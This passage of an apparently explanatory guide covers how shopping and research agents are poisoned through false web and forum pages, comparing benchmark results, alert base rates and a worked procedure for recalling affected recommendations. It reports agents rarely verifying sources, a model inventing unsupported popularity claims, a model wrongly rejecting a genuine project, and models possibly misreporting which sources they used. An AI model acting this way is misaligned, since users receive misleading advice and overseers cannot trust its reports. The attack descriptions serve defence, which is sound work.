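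Agents verified anything in only about 2 per cent of exposed runs with the ordinary prompt and 17 per cent with the cautionary one. With the cautionary prompt, 23 runs adopted the false brand and then verified it (11, 9 and 3 for the three kinds of page), and the reported rates imply that 17 of them recovered. These figures do not support Bi and colleagues' conclusion that verification after adoption rarely leads to recovery. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that agents failed mainly because they did not check.

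### Conflicting results between benchmarks

An operator might hope to solve the problem by choosing a resistant model. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The share of attacks that led to endorsement ranged from 0.0 to 31.4 per cent. Four of the models also appear in FORGE, with very different results:

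| Model | Endorsement, Chen and colleagues | Fooled rate, FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 13.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash did worst of 13 models in one test and best of 12 in the other. The tests differ in language, subject and the kind of false page, so a good score on either is poor evidence that a model is safe for shopping. A model can also score zero by rejecting too much. In a separate test with no false pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a genuine software project in 8 of 10 cases.

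The effect of reasoning also differs between the benchmarks. In FORGE, switching on reasoning raised the fooled rate by 18 points for one small model and 9 for another. In HAE-GEO, it lowered the rate by 9 to 20 points in two other models. Unlike FORGE's models, HAE-GEO's agents could search for more evidence while they reasoned. This probably explains some of the difference, though few HAE-GEO agents made a proper check.

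The number of separate sources matters in both tests. Chen and colleagues found that endorsement of the false claim rose with the number of distinct sources supporting it, but not when the same source appeared repeatedly. Text hidden in a page's code almost never worked, while several apparently independent pages worked in 25 per cent of cases, and in 37 per cent when they also cited one another. The receipt already groups copied sources and counts them once, but this helps only if the harness detects their common origin.

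### Pages that reappear across many questions

A single user-written page can affect many recommendations because agents keep retrieving it. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave research agents 176 questions in 11 groups. User-written sites supplied 17 to 23 per cent of the URLs that three open agents retrieved. One agent retrieved the same video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

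A page's recurrence is the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it. An operator can calculate this from the agent's receipts. If the forum thread P5 appears in 60 of 100 searches for bedroom heaters, its recurrence is 0.6, and it is worth checking more often than a page that appears once.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated a short false addition to one such page. The agents received the altered text in 57 to 76 per cent of runs. According to the abstract, 38 to 51 per cent of reports cited it, but the introduction gives the same range as the share of reports that mentioned the promoted item when the agent had received the text. If the introduction is right, reports mentioned the item in between 22 and 39 per cent of all runs, which is the product of the two rates.

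Removing all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse. For the heater, it would also remove the only evidence about owners who sleep with it running. Simple software for detecting unusual text did not reliably find the additions.

### Signals that deserve a check

Because no automatic test is dependable, the signals below should lead to a closer look, not to automatic removal of the page.

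| Signal | Receipt fields | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only new pages mention the product | Publication dates and result lists | A genuine launch | Whether an established shop stocks it |
| Pages from different publishers have nearly identical wording | Snapshots and passages | A press release | Whether anyone tested the product independently |
| The text at one address has changed | Content hashes from different receipts | New replies or a correction | What was added, and by whom |
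| All the support comes from one class of page | Control field | Only owners know about daily use | Whether another class of page agrees |
| The answer reports popularity that no page mentions | Passage check | A careless summary | Which page introduced the product |

The last signal comes from FORGE, where two models described an invented screen protector as popular in online communities, although none of the altered pages contained this claim. Phrases of this kind were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers where the model was fooled as in other answers.

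The Apollo-9 would have triggered the first signal because every page about it was only days old. It might have passed the wording check, because the insider deliberately varied the articles' angles.

Suppose the auditor applies these checks to P5. A receipt from 2 November 2026 has a different hash for the thread, so she compares the two snapshots and finds two later posts praising the heater. Both contain a sentence from the maker's press release, P6. The operator kept no snapshot of P6, so the auditor reloads it and uses the stored hash to confirm that its text has not changed. The posts look suspicious, but an owner could have copied the sentence honestly. On 18 January 2027, the forum's moderators confirm that a marketing agency ran both accounts.

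### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 1 page in 500 is poisoned, and a check catches 80 per cent of poisoned pages but also flags 2 per cent of clean ones. For 100,000 pages, the results are:

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 200 | 99,800 |
| Alerts | 160 | 1,996 |

Only 160 of the 2,156 alerts are right, or about 7 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same figure directly:

(0.002 × 0.80) / (0.002 × 0.80 + 0.998 × 0.02) = 0.074

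A person spending five minutes on each alert would need 180 hours to review them all, and the check would still have missed 40 poisoned pages. If the check's errors were independent, about 15 per cent of recommendations based on eight clean pages would trigger at least one false alert.

If a second check with the same error rates also had to flag a page before an alert was raised, and the two checks made independent errors, the share of correct alerts would rise to 76 per cent, but the number of poisoned pages caught would fall from 160 to 128. In practice the errors overlap, because a genuine product launch produces new pages and repeated wording at the same time.

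Checks are more useful when they concentrate on pages that are more likely to be poisoned. If 1 in 50 user-written pages at rank 1 were poisoned, 45 per cent of the original check's alerts would be correct. The harness can handle most alerts by making the agent search for evidence from another class of page. People can then review only the cases where that search finds nothing and the product could cause serious harm.

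### A false claim with a tidy receipt

A receipt can show no problems even when the evidence is false. Suppose a manipulator had also published two invented noise tests on apparently unrelated sites, and the agent had not found P4. The pages would load normally, their hashes would match, and the quoted passages would support the claim. Because the two sources would seem to have separate origins and nothing would contradict them, the heater's noise claim would be labeled "strong".

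Better logging cannot correct this, because every entry would be accurate. In HAE-GEO, agents recognised poisoned evidence less often when it came with apparent proof, and an auditor reading the same passages might make the same mistake. The operator will therefore often learn about a poisoned page from a complaint, a journalist or, as with P5, a site's moderators.

### Recalling advice based on a known bad page

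Once the moderators have confirmed that the posts are false, the operator first stops the agent from using P5 by blocking the thread's address in the harness and deleting any notes in the agent's memory that came from the thread. The operator also checks new fetch records for several days, because a provider's tool may still return a stored copy.

The operator next identifies the recommendations for which the model received the false posts. They search the fetch records for every address that leads to the thread, and the stored passages for copies of the posts on other sites. If a fetch has no snapshot but its hash matches that of a poisoned snapshot, the model received the same text. If a later reply has changed the hash, the fetch time shows whether the agent loaded the page after the false posts appeared.

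In this invented case, 1,200 recommendations opened the thread while it contained the posts:

| What the receipt records | Recommendations | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Used and cited | 40 | Reviews every one |
| Used but not cited | 260 | Reviews every one |
| Opened but reportedly not used | 900 | Tests a random sample |

Searching only the citations would find 40 recommendations and miss the 260 that used the thread without citing it, including the one for the bedroom heater. The operator should also search the extracts in the result lists, because a model can rely on an extract without opening the page.

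The operator should test a sample of the remaining 900, because the model itself assigns the "used" label and may be wrong about what it used. If removal tests on 59 of them find no effect, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the thread influenced at most about 5 per cent of the 900 (45 recommendations), provided the tests detect every real effect. If the tests find an effect, the operator should extend the review to similar cases.

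The review should also cover answers that did not recommend the heater the posts praised. A false post could, for example, lead an agent to reject a quieter heater. Chen and colleagues found that some answers moved towards the manipulator's aim without endorsing the product. With the most effective type of attack, this happened in 15 per cent of the cases that counted as failures.

For each recommendation that used the thread, the reviewer checks whether the advice still holds without it. If other evidence supports the same choice, correcting the receipt may be enough. If the choice changes or loses its main support, the operator should warn the user, starting with purchases that could be dangerous or that the user can still cancel or return. When the possible harm is serious, the operator should warn the user without waiting for this check.

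For the heater's buyer, the warning could read:

> On 3 December we recommended a heater partly because of posts in an owners' forum thread. A marketing agency wrote two of those posts. Without the thread, our agent usually chose a different heater. An independent test measured the heater we recommended at 42 decibels. We can help you return it if you want.

The operator then adds an entry to her receipt and leaves the original unchanged:

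```json
{
  "source": "P5",
  "recall": {
    "finding": "marketing agency wrote two posts",
    "evidence": "moderators' notice, 18 January 2027",
    "decided_by": "person",
    "affected_claims": ["C5"],
    "user_warned": "2027-01-19"
  }
}
```

The operator will be unable to warn some users directly because their receipts were deleted, either at their request or when the retention period ended. The operator can count the deleted receipts from its log but cannot tell which of them listed P5. It can warn those users only through a public notice that names the heater and gives the dates of the false posts.
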